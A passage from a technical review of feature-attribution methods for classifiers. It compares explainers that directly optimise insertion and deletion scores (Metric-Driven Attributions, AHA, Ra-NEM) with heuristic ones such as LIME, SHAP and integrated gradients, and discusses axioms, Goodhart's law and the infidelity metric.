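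A third stage assigns the patches values that fall from each patch to the next and whose running total follows the model's output as closely as possible. This stage is designed for magnitude-aligned scoring (MAS), a variant of insertion and deletion that penalises values out of proportion to their effect. It also avoids the evenly spaced values of Zhou and Shah's explainer.

On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, Metric-Driven Attributions reached an insertion score of 0.856. The best of seven other explainers, TIS, scored 0.761. TIS measures the model's output on many partial sets of patches. It did better on deletion, where lower is better, scoring 0.196 against 0.232 for Metric-Driven Attributions. Walker and colleagues attribute this result to their use of insertion to decide the top places in the ranking. The difference between the insertion and deletion scores, which corresponds to Δ, was still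 higher for their method, at 0.624 against 0.565. Their method took about 13 seconds per explanation.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, had also ordered image regions greedily, but they did not optimise insertion or deletion itself. They optimise the sum of four other scores for a set of regions:

- confidence, which is high when the selected regions look to the model like a normal input;
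- effectiveness, which is high when the regions differ from one another;
- consistency, which is high when the selected regions alone produce internal features like those of the target;
- collaboration, which is high when the rest of the image, without those regions, produces features unlike the target's.

The last two resemble insertion and deletion, although they compare internal features instead of outputs.

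Chen and colleagues argue that this sum is monotone and submodular. If so, a classic theorem guarantees that greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Their proof depends heavily on the assumption that each added region "is contributing to model interpretation". The effectiveness score adds up each region's distance to its nearest neighbour in the set, so two regions at a distance of 1 score 2. Adding a near-copy of the first region lowers the total to about 1, so this part of the sum is not monotone by itself. The guarantee also covers only the sum of the four scores, so a set could come close to the best possible sum and still have poor insertion and deletion scores.

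The experiments show that the search depends on a good starting point. Chen and colleagues group patches into regions using an existing attribution, and they got their best results with HSIC-Attribution, the heuristic explainer from *Making Sense of Dependence*. On a dataset of bird photographs, the search improved HSIC-Attribution's insertion score from 0.684 to 0.726 and its deletion score from 0.065 to 0.061. On celebrity faces, the insertion gain was smaller, from 0.569 to 0.575, and deletion improved from 0.115 to 0.105. When they searched over plain square patches instead, deletion was worse than HSIC-Attribution's score on both datasets at all three patch sizes they tried.

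The four parts also contributed unevenly. On the faces, effectiveness alone gave an insertion score of 0.562, close to the 0.575 for the sum of all four, even though it doesn't depend on which class the model predicted. Consistency and collaboration together gave only 0.362 on the faces, but on the birds they did nearly as well as all four.

### Training a network on a softened ranking

A search must start again for every image. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) instead train a network that takes an image and outputs a complete heatmap. Their method, Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), optimises insertion and deletion during training by replacing the ranking with a soft version.

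A hard ranking of N regions can be written as a table with N rows and N columns. A 1 means that the region in that row takes the place in that column, and every other entry is 0. In the soft version, the entries are fractions and every row and column still adds up to 1, so a region can be 73% in first place and 27% in second. To compute the table, AHA sets up N target values, evenly spaced from 1 down to 1/N. It then compares each region's score aᵢ with each target value pⱼ:

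Lᵢⱼ = −(aᵢ − pⱼ)²

During training, the method adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to expose the network to different orders, and divides by a temperature τ that controls how soft the result is. Finally, it takes exponentials and rescales the rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1. This last step is the Sinkhorn algorithm, and the whole procedure is called Gumbel-Sinkhorn.

If there are only two regions and we leave out the noise, the first region's share of first place is 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁ − a₂)/2τ)). For example, if the regions are a dog and some grass, τ is 1, and the dog's score is higher by 2, the dog has 73% of first place and the grass has 27%. If the gap grows to 6, the dog's share rises to 95%, and if the scores are equal, each region has half.

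Adding up the shares of the first k places gives a soft top-k mask. For k = 1 and a gap of 2, the first deletion step fades the dog 73% of the way to the reference value and the grass 27%. Raising the dog's score a little fades the dog slightly more and the grass slightly less. The classifier's output changes smoothly, which gives the optimiser a gradient to follow. The loss is the soft deletion score minus the soft insertion score, plus a small penalty for isolated bright pixels.

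For individual pixels, the table would have 2.5 billion entries, so AHA averages the heatmap over a grid of between 7 × 7 and 28 × 28 squares and ranks the squares. It also estimates each curve from 16 steps. Schinagl and colleagues have a second reason for using squares. A network trained on single pixels could learn fine patterns that exploit weaknesses of the classifier, and score well without finding what matters in the image. They change the size and position of the grid at random so that the network does not adapt to one layout.

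Schinagl and colleagues' results do not show whether squares prevent the shortcuts they fear. Finer fixed grids scored better: insertion minus deletion was 0.671 with 7 × 7 squares, 0.698 with 14 × 14 and 0.710 with 28 × 28. Random sizes scored 0.715. They report no run on single pixels, and a higher score would not rule out shortcuts, because exploiting a weakness would also raise the score.

After training, AHA needs one pass through the network per image. It can refine the result with a few gradient steps on the same loss for that image. Schinagl and colleagues compared it with other explainers of ViT-B/16 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, averaging over black, grey and blurred reference values. They repeated the comparison using the test setup from Metric-Driven Attributions, which has 5,000 images that the model classifies with high confidence, a blurred reference for insertion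 and a black one for deletion.

| Explainer | Insertion minus deletion, all images | Insertion minus deletion, 5,000 images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.527 | 0.756 | 0.547 |
| TIS | 0.496 | 0.565 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.473 | 0.716 | 0.016 |
| Metric-Driven Attributions | 0.456 | 0.624 | 13.645 |
| Bi-Attn | 0.436 | 0.542 | 0.254 |

On the full set, the heuristic TIS beats both metric-optimising explainers unless AHA refines its result. Metric-Driven Attributions beats TIS only under its own evaluation rules. The two comparisons use different images and different reference values, so we can't tell which difference caused the reversal. But the advantage of optimising a score clearly can depend on computing that score the same way the optimiser did.

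Training AHA for ViT-B/16 took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards. Including training, AHA takes less total time than Metric-Driven Attributions after about 1,200 explanations, and less than TIS after about 14,000. Each new classifier normally needs its own explainer, because an explainer trained on another classifier can miss what the new one uses. Schinagl and colleagues showed this by retraining a classifier with a small white circle in every training picture of sunglasses. The retrained classifier recognised every sunglasses picture that had the circle. They explained it with an AHA network trained on the original classifier. The first heatmap looked plausible, but it highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and moved to the circle only over five refinement steps.

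### Training with random cut-offs

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) avoid the large table in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. The insertion score is an average over all cut-offs k, so if we pick k at random, keep the top k pixels and record the output, the result equals the insertion score on average. A network can therefore learn to raise the score using a few random cut-offs per image.

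Their explainer, Ra-NEM, is a network that reads the classifier's hidden layers and gives each pixel a score. For every training image, it goes through these steps:

1. Draw six values of k, one from each sixth of the range from 1 to 50,176.
2. For each k, add Gumbel noise to every pixel's score and keep the k highest. The result is a random choice of k pixels that favours those with high scores.
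3. Replace the other pixels with black, blur or random noise, and run the classifier.
4. Adjust the network to raise the probability of the originally predicted class.

Ra-NEM either fully keeps or fully replaces each pixel, whereas AHA can fade pixels partway. A yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, so for the adjustment in step 4 Ra-NEM treats each pixel's inclusion as a smooth function of how far its score is above or below the cut-off. Møller and colleagues expect the method to suit text because its masks contain no half-faded features, and half a word makes no sense. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) already optimises a similar curve for language models, and also tests the approach on the patches of one photograph of a dog and a cat.

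The loss only rewards keeping the top pixels. It has no term for removing them first, which is how Petsiuk and colleagues compute deletion. Møller and colleagues prove that insertion and deletion are equivalent when both use the same reference value, but their deletion formula removes the least important pixels first, so it gives the insertion curve turned upside down. A ranking that is best for insertion may therefore not be best for the usual deletion score.

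Training took between 12 and 16 minutes, depending on the classifier. Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM on four ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 images. The comparison included RISE, the explainer that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed along with the two scores, which averages many random masks weighted by the model's output. It also included IBA, which limits how much information from each part of the image gets through, and NEMt, an earlier network that predicts a mask. The figures are insertion minus deletion:

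| Explainer | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Average | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.004 |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | not run | 0.455 | 0.240 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.423 | 0.005 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 | 12.835 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 | 0.092 |

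Ra-NEM has the highest average, but IBA's average covers only three models. On those three, Ra-NEM averages 0.490, which cuts its lead over IBA from 0.039 to 0.035. On VGG16, Ra-NEM came fifth of nine, behind RISE, IBA and two explainers not in the table. Møller and colleagues suggest that the method sometimes picks the wrong area because it predicts the ranking without checking it against the classifier's output. AHA's refinement steps address that weakness, though nobody appears to have combined them with Ra-NEM.

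The ResNet50 result may also be slightly lucky. Five further training runs with the same settings scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the 0.607 in the table, though all above RISE. (A separate ResNet50 comparison in the paper should not be used as it stands, because its figures for the unmodified gradient methods are the averages over all four classifiers. It gives integrated gradients 0.374, for example, where the ResNet50 result is 0.397.)

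Møller and colleagues ran three further tests:

- **Robustness.** They measured how much the attribution changes when they add slight noise to the image, where lower is better. Ra-NEM had the best average, 0.152 against 0.189 for IBA. On the three models that both explained, the gap nearly disappears (0.184 against 0.189).
- **Randomisation.** They scrambled the classifier's weights and compared the new attributions with the old ones. The rank correlation was 0.051, so the attributions do depend on the classifier. But Ra-NEM reads the classifier's hidden layers, so scrambling the weights also scrambles its own input, and a low correlation is what we would expect however good or bad the attributions are.
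- **Minimal deletion.** They measured how much of the image they had to black out before the predicted class changed. On ResNet50 it was 16.8% for Ra-NEM and 24.2% for RISE. On ConvNeXt it was 21.2% and 43.8%. This is good evidence that Ra-NEM also places pixels well for deletion, which its loss does not directly reward, but the test is too close to the deletion score to count as independent support.

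Ra-NEM ranks single pixels during training, which Schinagl and colleagues avoided for fear of shortcuts. Its heatmaps often pick out thin shapes, such as the outline of a hammerhead. Møller and colleagues infer that the classifier does not need most of the hammerhead. Alternatively, an outline on a black or blurred background may be enough to trigger the class, even if the classifier relied on more than the outline in the original photograph. The insertion score would be high in both cases. The same question applies to other optimisers, such as Ensemble Quantile Optimization in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025).

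### What a single ranking leaves out

All these explainers return one ranking, which is used at every cut-off. Møller and colleagues identify the condition under which this loses nothing. They call it monotonicity, and it requires the best set of n features to lie inside the best set of n + 1 for every n. We can then rank the features in the order in which they join the best sets, so the top n features are always the best possible n. Monotonicity holds, for example, if the output is a sum of separate contributions, because the best n features are then those with the n largest contributions.

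It fails when features work together. In the four-feature example that misled greedy search, the best single feature was a, but the best pair was b and c. No ranking can put a first and also have b and c as its top two. The ranking with the best Δ starts with b and c, so its top feature is b, although a does more by itself. Likewise, the brightest 5% of pixels on a heatmap may not be the best 5%, even if the optimiser has found the best possible ranking.

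Møller and colleagues concede that monotonicity is "arguably unrealistic for many real world models", but reply that Ra-NEM can run without it and that anyone who presents a single heatmap implicitly assumes it. The reply is fair as a comparison with other explainers, since LIME and integrated gradients also produce a single ranking. But the alternative they mention, a separate map for each cut-off, is practical. Hase and colleagues did the equivalent for text, and a mask optimised for 10% of an image can be the best 10% without containing the best 5%. The drawback is that the reader no longer has a single picture that covers all sizes.

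### Repeated claims to be first

Møller and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had approached attribution by optimising the insertion or deletion curve directly. But AHA did so earlier in 2026, and Metric-Driven Attributions, by Walker and colleagues, did so in 2025. Walker and colleagues ask why researchers who assess attributions with metrics don't also use those metrics to generate them, and they claim the first attribution algorithm driven directly by the metrics that assess it. However, Hase and colleagues had searched for high-scoring explanations in 2021, as had Zhou and Shah in 2022. Neither Møller's paper nor Walker's cites these two earlier works, which dealt mainly with text. Training with random cut-offs appears to be a new way of optimising the curve for image explainers, but the idea of optimising it is not new.

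## Why have most attribution methods been built from heuristics?

Since 2015, researchers have scored attributions by removing features, and by 2021 Hase and colleagues were searching for the attributions that scored best. Yet most new explainers still start from a notion of importance. Sundararajan and colleagues gave the clearest early reason when they introduced integrated gradients in 2017, which was that they distrusted removal tests. The other reasons come mostly from later researchers who optimised a metric and asked why so few people had done so before.

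### Many of the methods are older than the metrics

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced gradient heatmaps for image classifiers two years before Samek and colleagues published their removal test. It showed that the heatmaps could help locate and outline objects, although the classifier had learned only from image labels. Researchers were still using this kind of evidence in 2017. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal drew the tightest box around each mask and found that it failed to match the object 36.7% of the time, close to the 34.3% error of a method trained on hand-drawn boxes. This is good evidence that the masks are plausible, but it only weakly supports their faithfulness to the classifier.

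LIME had broader experimental support. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) lists six experiments from the original LIME paper, three with simulated users and three with real ones. One simulation checked whether LIME picked the features a classifier relied on, using classifiers simple enough for those features to be known. In the experiments with real users, people used explanations to choose the better of two classifiers, improve a model's features and spot a classifier's faults.

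Ribeiro and colleagues also compared LIME with a simple search. It greedily removed the features that contributed most to the predicted class, and stopped when the prediction changed or it had removed ten. So the idea of searching for an explanation was available by 2016, but there was no widely accepted score to search on. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced insertion and deletion in 2018, and DeYoung and colleagues introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency in 2019. Nobody could have optimised those scores when designing gradient heatmaps, LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients. (Samek's score did exist before the last three.)

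The dates don't explain why researchers kept building explainers from heuristics after 2019. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) built a new explainer on top of integrated gradients and also introduced a metric to score it. Heuristic explainers have kept appearing since, including *DAVE* (2026), which works from the gradients of vision transformers. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers* (Sula, 2026) took the principle of an explainer that combines attention with gradients and applied it to a different set of internal features. It then scored the result on three faithfulness metrics and found improvements of between 1.8% and 43.0%. Zhou and Shah had already questioned this practice of building an explainer first and scoring it afterwards in 2022.

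### Distrust of removal tests

Sundararajan and colleagues objected that removing features may lower the output only because the altered image is unlike the training data. Hand-drawn boxes did not solve their problem either. In one of their examples, integrated gradients highlighted part of a leaf in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, and comparing the attribution with a box would not show whether the attribution was wrong or the classifier really used the leaf.

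They therefore looked for properties that they could prove without testing any particular model. Three of these axioms are:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature's attribution is not zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** If two networks give the same output for every input, they get the same attributions, even if they compute the output differently.
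- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the output on the input and the output on the baseline.

The plain gradient fails sensitivity, as we saw with the one-variable network that flattened out at 1. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes sensitivity but fails implementation invariance, yet it scored best on the removal test in Samek and colleagues' experiments. So from the start, choosing an explainer by the axioms gave a different result from choosing one by the removal test.

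Two further axioms narrow the choice. Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Dummy requires that a feature the model ignores gets zero. Only path methods, which add up the gradient along some route from the baseline to the input, always satisfy these two axioms together with implementation invariance and completeness. If we also require interchangeable features with equal values to get equal attributions, the only method left is integrated gradients, which takes the straight route. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that the axiomatic approach is appealing because a set of axioms can be strict enough that only one method satisfies them all.

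But the axioms don't fully determine the attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that if we allow averaging over several routes, the Shapley value also satisfies the axioms, and it can give a different answer. The axioms don't determine the baseline either. Integrated gradients also has a version of the problem that led to the axioms. With a black baseline, it evaluates the network on darkened copies of the photograph, which may also be unlike the training data.

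Sarpong and Commey defend axioms in 2026, partly because a theorem about a method holds on every benchmark. They see choosing a method as choosing which axioms to keep, and do not claim that axioms identify the correct attribution. They cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can satisfy even a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Some axioms also need to be tested in practice. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) proposes using the network to generate features that have a particular effect on the output, then checking whether an explainer treats those features the way an axiom requires. The generated features are artificial inputs, so this test brings back some of the doubt that the axioms were meant to avoid.

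Axioms also don't rule out optimisation altogether. Zhou and Shah's beam search uses only the model's outputs, so it satisfies implementation invariance as long as it breaks ties the same way each time. Ra-NEM uses the classifier's hidden layers, so it could fail that axiom. The beam search does fail the dummy axiom, because if a sentence contains two words that the model ignores, both should get zero, but the search has to rank one above the other.

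There are good reasons to distrust removal tests, but they apply to the scores themselves, not just to optimising them. Anyone who rejects removal tests for these reasons should not use them to show that a heuristic explainer is better than its rivals.

### Cost

Zhou and Shah suggest that researchers presumed optimising a metric was intractable, and so did not use metrics as definitions. The presumption was reasonable for single pixels, because a greedy search over every pixel of an ordinary image takes billions of model calls, while a gradient heatmap takes one backward pass. Walker and colleagues could search directly in 2025 partly because vision transformers divide an image into a few hundred patches.

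For short texts, computing time was never a strong reason to rely on heuristics. Greedy search on a 19-word sentence takes 380 model calls. Integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient calls, and for LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of an input in one timing test and 15,000 in their experiments. In 2016, they needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception image classifier with LIME. If researchers were willing to wait that long, they could have waited for a search over words.

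Zhou and Shah add that people rarely need explanations in real time. Developers mostly use them for debugging and auditing, where a better explanation is often worth a longer wait. That seems right for an engineer studying fifty errors, but less so for a company that must explain every automated decision.

Trained explainers help the company more than the engineer. They reduce the computation for each explanation to about that of a gradient heatmap, but only after a training run for each new classifier. Schinagl and colleagues also note that training needs representative data for the classifier, which may be unavailable if the classifier is proprietary. Someone with no training data and one unusual prediction to explain still has to choose between a heuristic and a search.

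### Ranks and amounts

Most removal metrics depend only on the order of the features, so optimising them produces only an order, which is not always enough. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from a person's credit history. An applicant who wants to know how much of her premium comes from a missed payment needs an amount, and the amounts for all the features should add up to the difference between her premium and the baseline premium.

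Zhou and Shah give three replies: researchers have hardly studied the use of amounts, popular metrics rarely consider them, and popular explanation tools often show only the top few features. They add that an optimiser could include metrics for amounts if such metrics became common. The reply about metrics is the weakest, because a metric that ignores amounts cannot show that they are unimportant.

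Metrics that do test amounts appeared soon afterwards. In 2024, Walker, Simon and colleagues proved in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* that adding a constant to every pixel's attribution value doesn't change the insertion and deletion scores. An unimportant background can therefore look moderately important without any penalty. They proposed magnitude-aligned scoring (MAS) instead, which Metric-Driven Attributions later used to set its values.

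For insertion, MAS rescales the model's output so that it runs from 0 to 1. At each step it also computes the restored features' share of the attribution's total. The score is the average of the output minus the gap between the output and this share. On "great superb film", the rescaled output is 0, 0.89, 1 and 1 as the words return in that order. Three attributions with the same ranking then get different scores:

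| Values for great, superb, film | Share of the total after 0, 1, 2 and 3 words | MAS insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 (ranks) | 0, 0.50, 0.83, 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.235, 0.215, 0 (Shapley values) | 0, 0.52, 1, 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.40, 0.05, 0 (rise in output as each word returns) | 0, 0.89, 1, 1 | 0.72 |

The values in the last row add up to 0.45, so they satisfy completeness and have no penalty. But they give "superb" one eighth of the credit of "great", even though either word alone brings the output to about 0.9. "Superb" gets little credit because "great" was already in the text when "superb" was put back. The Shapley values describe the two words better but get a lower score. So a metric for amounts can be optimised like any other, and its best answer can be just as questionable.

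Using the rise in output as a feature's value can also contradict the ranking. Walker and colleagues give an example in which the output goes from 0 to 3, stays at 3 and then rises to 4. The three patches would get values of 3, 0 and 1, which puts the third patch above the second. Their optimiser therefore requires the values to fall from each patch to the next.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, proposed a different test, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo). It divides the pixels into equal groups by attribution rank, replaces one group at a time with the image's average value, and records how far the output falls. For every pair of groups, SaCo adds the difference between their attributions if the group with the higher attribution causes at least as large a fall, and subtracts that difference otherwise. Dividing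 the total by the sum of all the differences gives a score between −1 and 1.

SaCo tests amounts less than this suggests. If every pair is in the right order, nothing is subtracted, so the score is 1 whatever the amounts are. The amounts only affect how much a mistake in the order counts. If each group contains a single feature, occlusion always scores 1 (unless its values are all equal), because it ranks features by exactly the falls that SaCo measures. Wu and colleagues found correlations of only 0.18 to 0.22 between SaCo and four existing metrics, compared with an average of 0.48 among those four. Some of that difference may come from SaCo removing groups one at a time instead of cumulatively, rather than from its use of amounts.

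Some users need to know how much each feature contributed, as with the insurance premium, and this is still a reason to prefer integrated gradients or the Shapley value in those cases. But most heatmap users only need to know where to look, so it is not a reason to avoid optimisation in general.

### Circularity and Goodhart's law

Praising an explainer for a high Δ is circular if it was optimised for Δ, but scoring it on something it did not optimise easily solves this problem.

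A more serious worry is that Δ may track faithfulness well enough among ordinary explainers but stop tracking it among attributions chosen for their high Δ. This would be an instance of Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the law to Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Strathern later generalised this to say that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it.

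To make this precise, write the metric as faithfulness plus an error. Among a handful of heuristic explainers, the one with the best score may well be the most faithful. A search compares far more candidates, and a 19-word sentence has about 10^17 rankings. The winner could be unusually faithful or could have an unusually large error in its favour. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three outcomes, which depend on whether extreme values are more common in the true goal or in the error:

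- In the benign case, the goal keeps improving as the metric rises, so optimisation remains useful.
- In the weak case, the correlation between them fades to zero among the highest scores, and further optimisation achieves nothing.
- In the strong case, the correlation becomes negative, and further optimisation makes the goal worse.

Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so any test of the law has to use a substitute. Zhou and Shah name three ways an optimised explanation could fail. It could overfit to the metric and do much worse on closely related ones. It could overfit to the model, by finding words whose removal has a large effect only in one odd fragment of the sentence. Or it could do badly on tests that do not use removal, such as recovering features that researchers planted in the data.

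Comparing an optimiser with LIME on those tests is useful, but the two explainers differ in more than the amount of search, so a difference in their scores could have other causes. Increasing the amount of optimisation would test the law more directly. We could run the beam search with 1, 10 and 100 beams and measure the independent scores as Δ rises. If they rise too, that points to the benign case. If they stay level, the extra search is wasted, and if they fall, the optimiser is making the explanations worse.

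Heuristic explainers still have this problem to some degree, because researchers try several designs and publish those that score well, which is a weak form of optimisation. *FocusViT* goes further. It starts from a heuristic that weights attention by gradients, then combines the model's layers according to their faithfulness on validation data.

### What is left in 2026

Researchers who now optimise metrics do not claim that the metrics are right. Walker and colleagues call the choice of an ideal metric an open problem. Schinagl and colleagues want to avoid the biases of heuristics, such as a tendency of gradient methods to highlight edges, but they concede that the insertion and deletion metrics are proxies and that the scores depend on the reference image and the method of removal.

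By 2026, the dates and the presumed difficulty of the search no longer explain a preference for heuristics on sentences or image patches. Compute still matters when explaining a single large input, and the size of each feature's contribution matters when people use the model's output as a number. It is also still reasonable to distrust removal tests, as long as the sceptic doesn't use them to promote heuristics.

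Many researchers accept a metric for comparing explainers but do not optimise it. Where the search is computationally feasible and a ranking is enough, Goodhart's law is the only one of these reasons that could justify this. It would require the metric to be reliable among heuristic attributions but unreliable among optimised ones, which experiments can check for particular metrics and models.

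## What do LIME, SHAP and other heuristic methods already optimise?

LIME and SHAP both solve optimisation problems, although Zhou and Shah call them heuristic because their designers did not start from the metrics that now score them. Each fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input and uses the fitted weights as the attribution. Choosing between these methods and a beam search on Δ is therefore partly a choice of objective.

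### LIME's objective

As before, let F(S) be the model's output when only the features in a set S remain. A linear model h predicts this output by adding up a constant and one weight for each feature present:

h(S) = w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over all features i in S

Ribeiro and colleagues look for the h that minimises

the sum over sampled sets S of π(S) × (F(S) − h(S))², plus Ω(h)

The squared term is the linear model's error on one altered copy. The factor π(S) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives less weight to errors on copies that are unlike the original. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(h) penalises complexity. For text, it is zero if at most K words have non-zero weights and infinite otherwise, so the user sees at most K words. This limit makes the exact problem intractable, so LIME approximates the solution. It picks K words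 with the Lasso, a regression that pushes small weights to zero, then fits their weights by least squares.

"Great superb film" is short enough that the fit can use all eight subsets, with no limit on the number of words. If π halves with each missing word, the fitted weights are 0.18 for "great", 0.16 for "superb" and 0 for "film". "Great" raises the output by 0.07 when "superb" is present and by 0.40 when it is absent. This π counts the first case twice as much as the second, so the weight for "great" is (2 × 0.07 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.18.

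A steeper π would move the weights towards the occlusion values, 0.07 and 0.05. So σ determines how much credit redundant words get, and the objective doesn't specify how to choose it. The fit also doesn't have to be exact anywhere. Here the linear model predicts 0.987 for the full review, but the actual output is 0.95.

### The Shapley value as a regression

Lundberg and Lee, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe LIME's choices of loss, weighting and penalty as heuristic and work out which choices would return the Shapley values. The answer is squared error, no penalty, and the weighting

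π(S) = (L − 1) / (C(L, s) × s × (L − s))

where L is the number of features, s is the number in S, and C(L, s) is the number of different sets of that size. For the empty and full sets the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite and the fit must be exact. This makes w₀ equal to the output on an empty input, and makes the other weights add up to the difference between the full and empty outputs, which is the completeness axiom. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) states that a weighted least-squares fit satisfies completeness only if both of these weights are infinite. Software can use a large number instead, and *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, suggests a million.

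For a 19-word sentence, the 19 one-word sets have a combined weight of 1, while the 92,378 nine-word sets have a combined weight of only 0.2. The regression therefore gives the most weight to texts that are nearly empty or nearly complete. LIME's weights instead fall as more words are removed. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the two weightings divide non-linear effects between features differently.

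With three words, all six partial reviews have the same weight, so we can solve the regression by hand. The values must add up to 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. Let w be the value for "great". "Great" on its own raises the output by 0.40, so the error is 0.40 − w. "Superb film" raises it by 0.38, and the predicted rise is 0.45 − w, so the error is w − 0.07. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest when w is halfway between 0.07 and 0.40, at 0.235. By the same argument, the value for "superb" is halfway between 0.05 and 0.38, at 0.215, and the value for "film" is 0. These are the Shapley values, and they add up to 0.45.

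Game theorists derived the Shapley value from axioms, and *FastSHAP* (2021) credits the later least-squares version to work from 1988. The least-squares objective is informative because it measures errors in predicting the model's outputs, although we could contrive an objective for any explainer after the fact. It is also useful in computation, since *FastSHAP* optimises it to obtain an explainer that does not have to solve a new regression for every input. AHA did the same for insertion and deletion in 2026.

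### One review under three objectives

| Attribution | What it predicts best | great | superb | film | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | The fall in output when one word goes | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.12 |
| LIME, with the weighting above | The output on texts similar to the review | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Shapley value | The output on all partial texts, with the full and empty texts exact | 0.235 | 0.215 | 0 | 0.45 |

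Each attribution scores best on its own objective. Occlusion predicts every single-word deletion exactly, while the Shapley values overstate the effect of deleting either adjective by 0.165. Over the six partial reviews, the Shapley values have a total squared error of 0.109, against 0.545 for occlusion. All three attributions rank the words in the order great, superb, film, so they have the same Δ of 0.1175.

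The rankings can differ too. If we replace "film" with "funny", and the output falls by a further 0.10 whenever "funny" is missing, occlusion gives "funny" 0.10 and ranks it first, ahead of "great" at 0.07. The Shapley value also gives "funny" 0.10, but ranks it last, behind the other two words at 0.235 and 0.215. The Shapley ranking has the best possible Δ, 0.0675, while the occlusion ranking has a Δ of −0.0575.

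But the Shapley value does not optimise Δ either. In the four-feature example where greedy search missed the best ranking, the Shapley values rank the features b, a, c, d. (We can compute this ranking from g alone, because the Shapley weights are the same for a set and its complement.) This ranking's Δ is 0.04, below both the greedy ranking's 0.06 and the best possible 0.14. The Shapley value spreads the joint effect of b and c over all orders in which they could appear, so it does not place them together at the top.

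### Infidelity, a metric with a formula for its best answer

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned this kind of prediction error into a metric. Let I be a random perturbation, a list of amounts to subtract from the input x. An attribution Φ predicts that the output will fall by IᵀΦ, which is each feature's change multiplied by its attribution, added up over the features. Infidelity is the expected squared gap between the predicted fall and the actual one:

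INFD(Φ) = E[(IᵀΦ − d)²], where d = f(x) − f(x − I)

Lower is better. To find the attribution with the lowest infidelity, expand the square:

INFD(Φ) = Φᵀ E[IIᵀ] Φ − 2Φᵀ E[I d] + E[d²]

This is a quadratic function of Φ, so its minimum is where its gradient is zero, which requires E[IIᵀ] Φ = E[I d]. If the matrix E[IIᵀ] is invertible, the best attribution is

Φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[I d]

For example, when f(x) = x² and x = 2, subtracting a perturbation I of 1 or 2 lowers the output by d = 3 or 4, respectively. If the two perturbations are equally likely, E[I²] is 2.5 and E[I d] is 5.5, so the best attribution is 5.5/2.5 = 2.2, with an infidelity of 0.4. The gradient is 4, which predicts falls of 4 and 8 and has an infidelity of 8.5.

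Yeh and colleagues write the formula with integrated gradients in place of d, and describe the result as combining integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They acknowledge that any attribution satisfying completeness could replace integrated gradients. But d alone is enough, so an explainer can compute the optimum from the model's outputs by regression.

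The choice of perturbation determines which known method comes out:

| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| Move one random feature by a tiny amount | The gradient |
| Set one random feature to zero | Occlusion |
| Set a random group of features to zero, using the Shapley weights | The Shapley value |
| Replace the whole input with a fixed baseline | Any attribution that satisfies completeness |

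Infidelity treats an attribution as an effect per unit of change, so Φ* has to be multiplied by the amounts removed to give occlusion or the Shapley value, or to satisfy completeness.

The Shapley result depends on the infinite weight for removing everything. If we drop that case in the film review and weight the other removals equally, the best values are 0.169, 0.149 and −0.066. "Film" gets a negative value even though it never affects the output, and the total is 0.252 instead of 0.45.

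With a single fixed baseline, infidelity is zero for every attribution that satisfies completeness, so it cannot rank them. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives (1, 0) and the Shapley value gives (½, ½). Both have zero infidelity because both add up to 1.

Yeh and colleagues also used the formula to design new explainers. One of them, Square, minimises infidelity for the removal of random square patches. They compared it with existing methods on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger ones (ImageNet), using the same square removals to compute the score:

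| Explainer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |
| SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | not reported |
| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Gradient | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |

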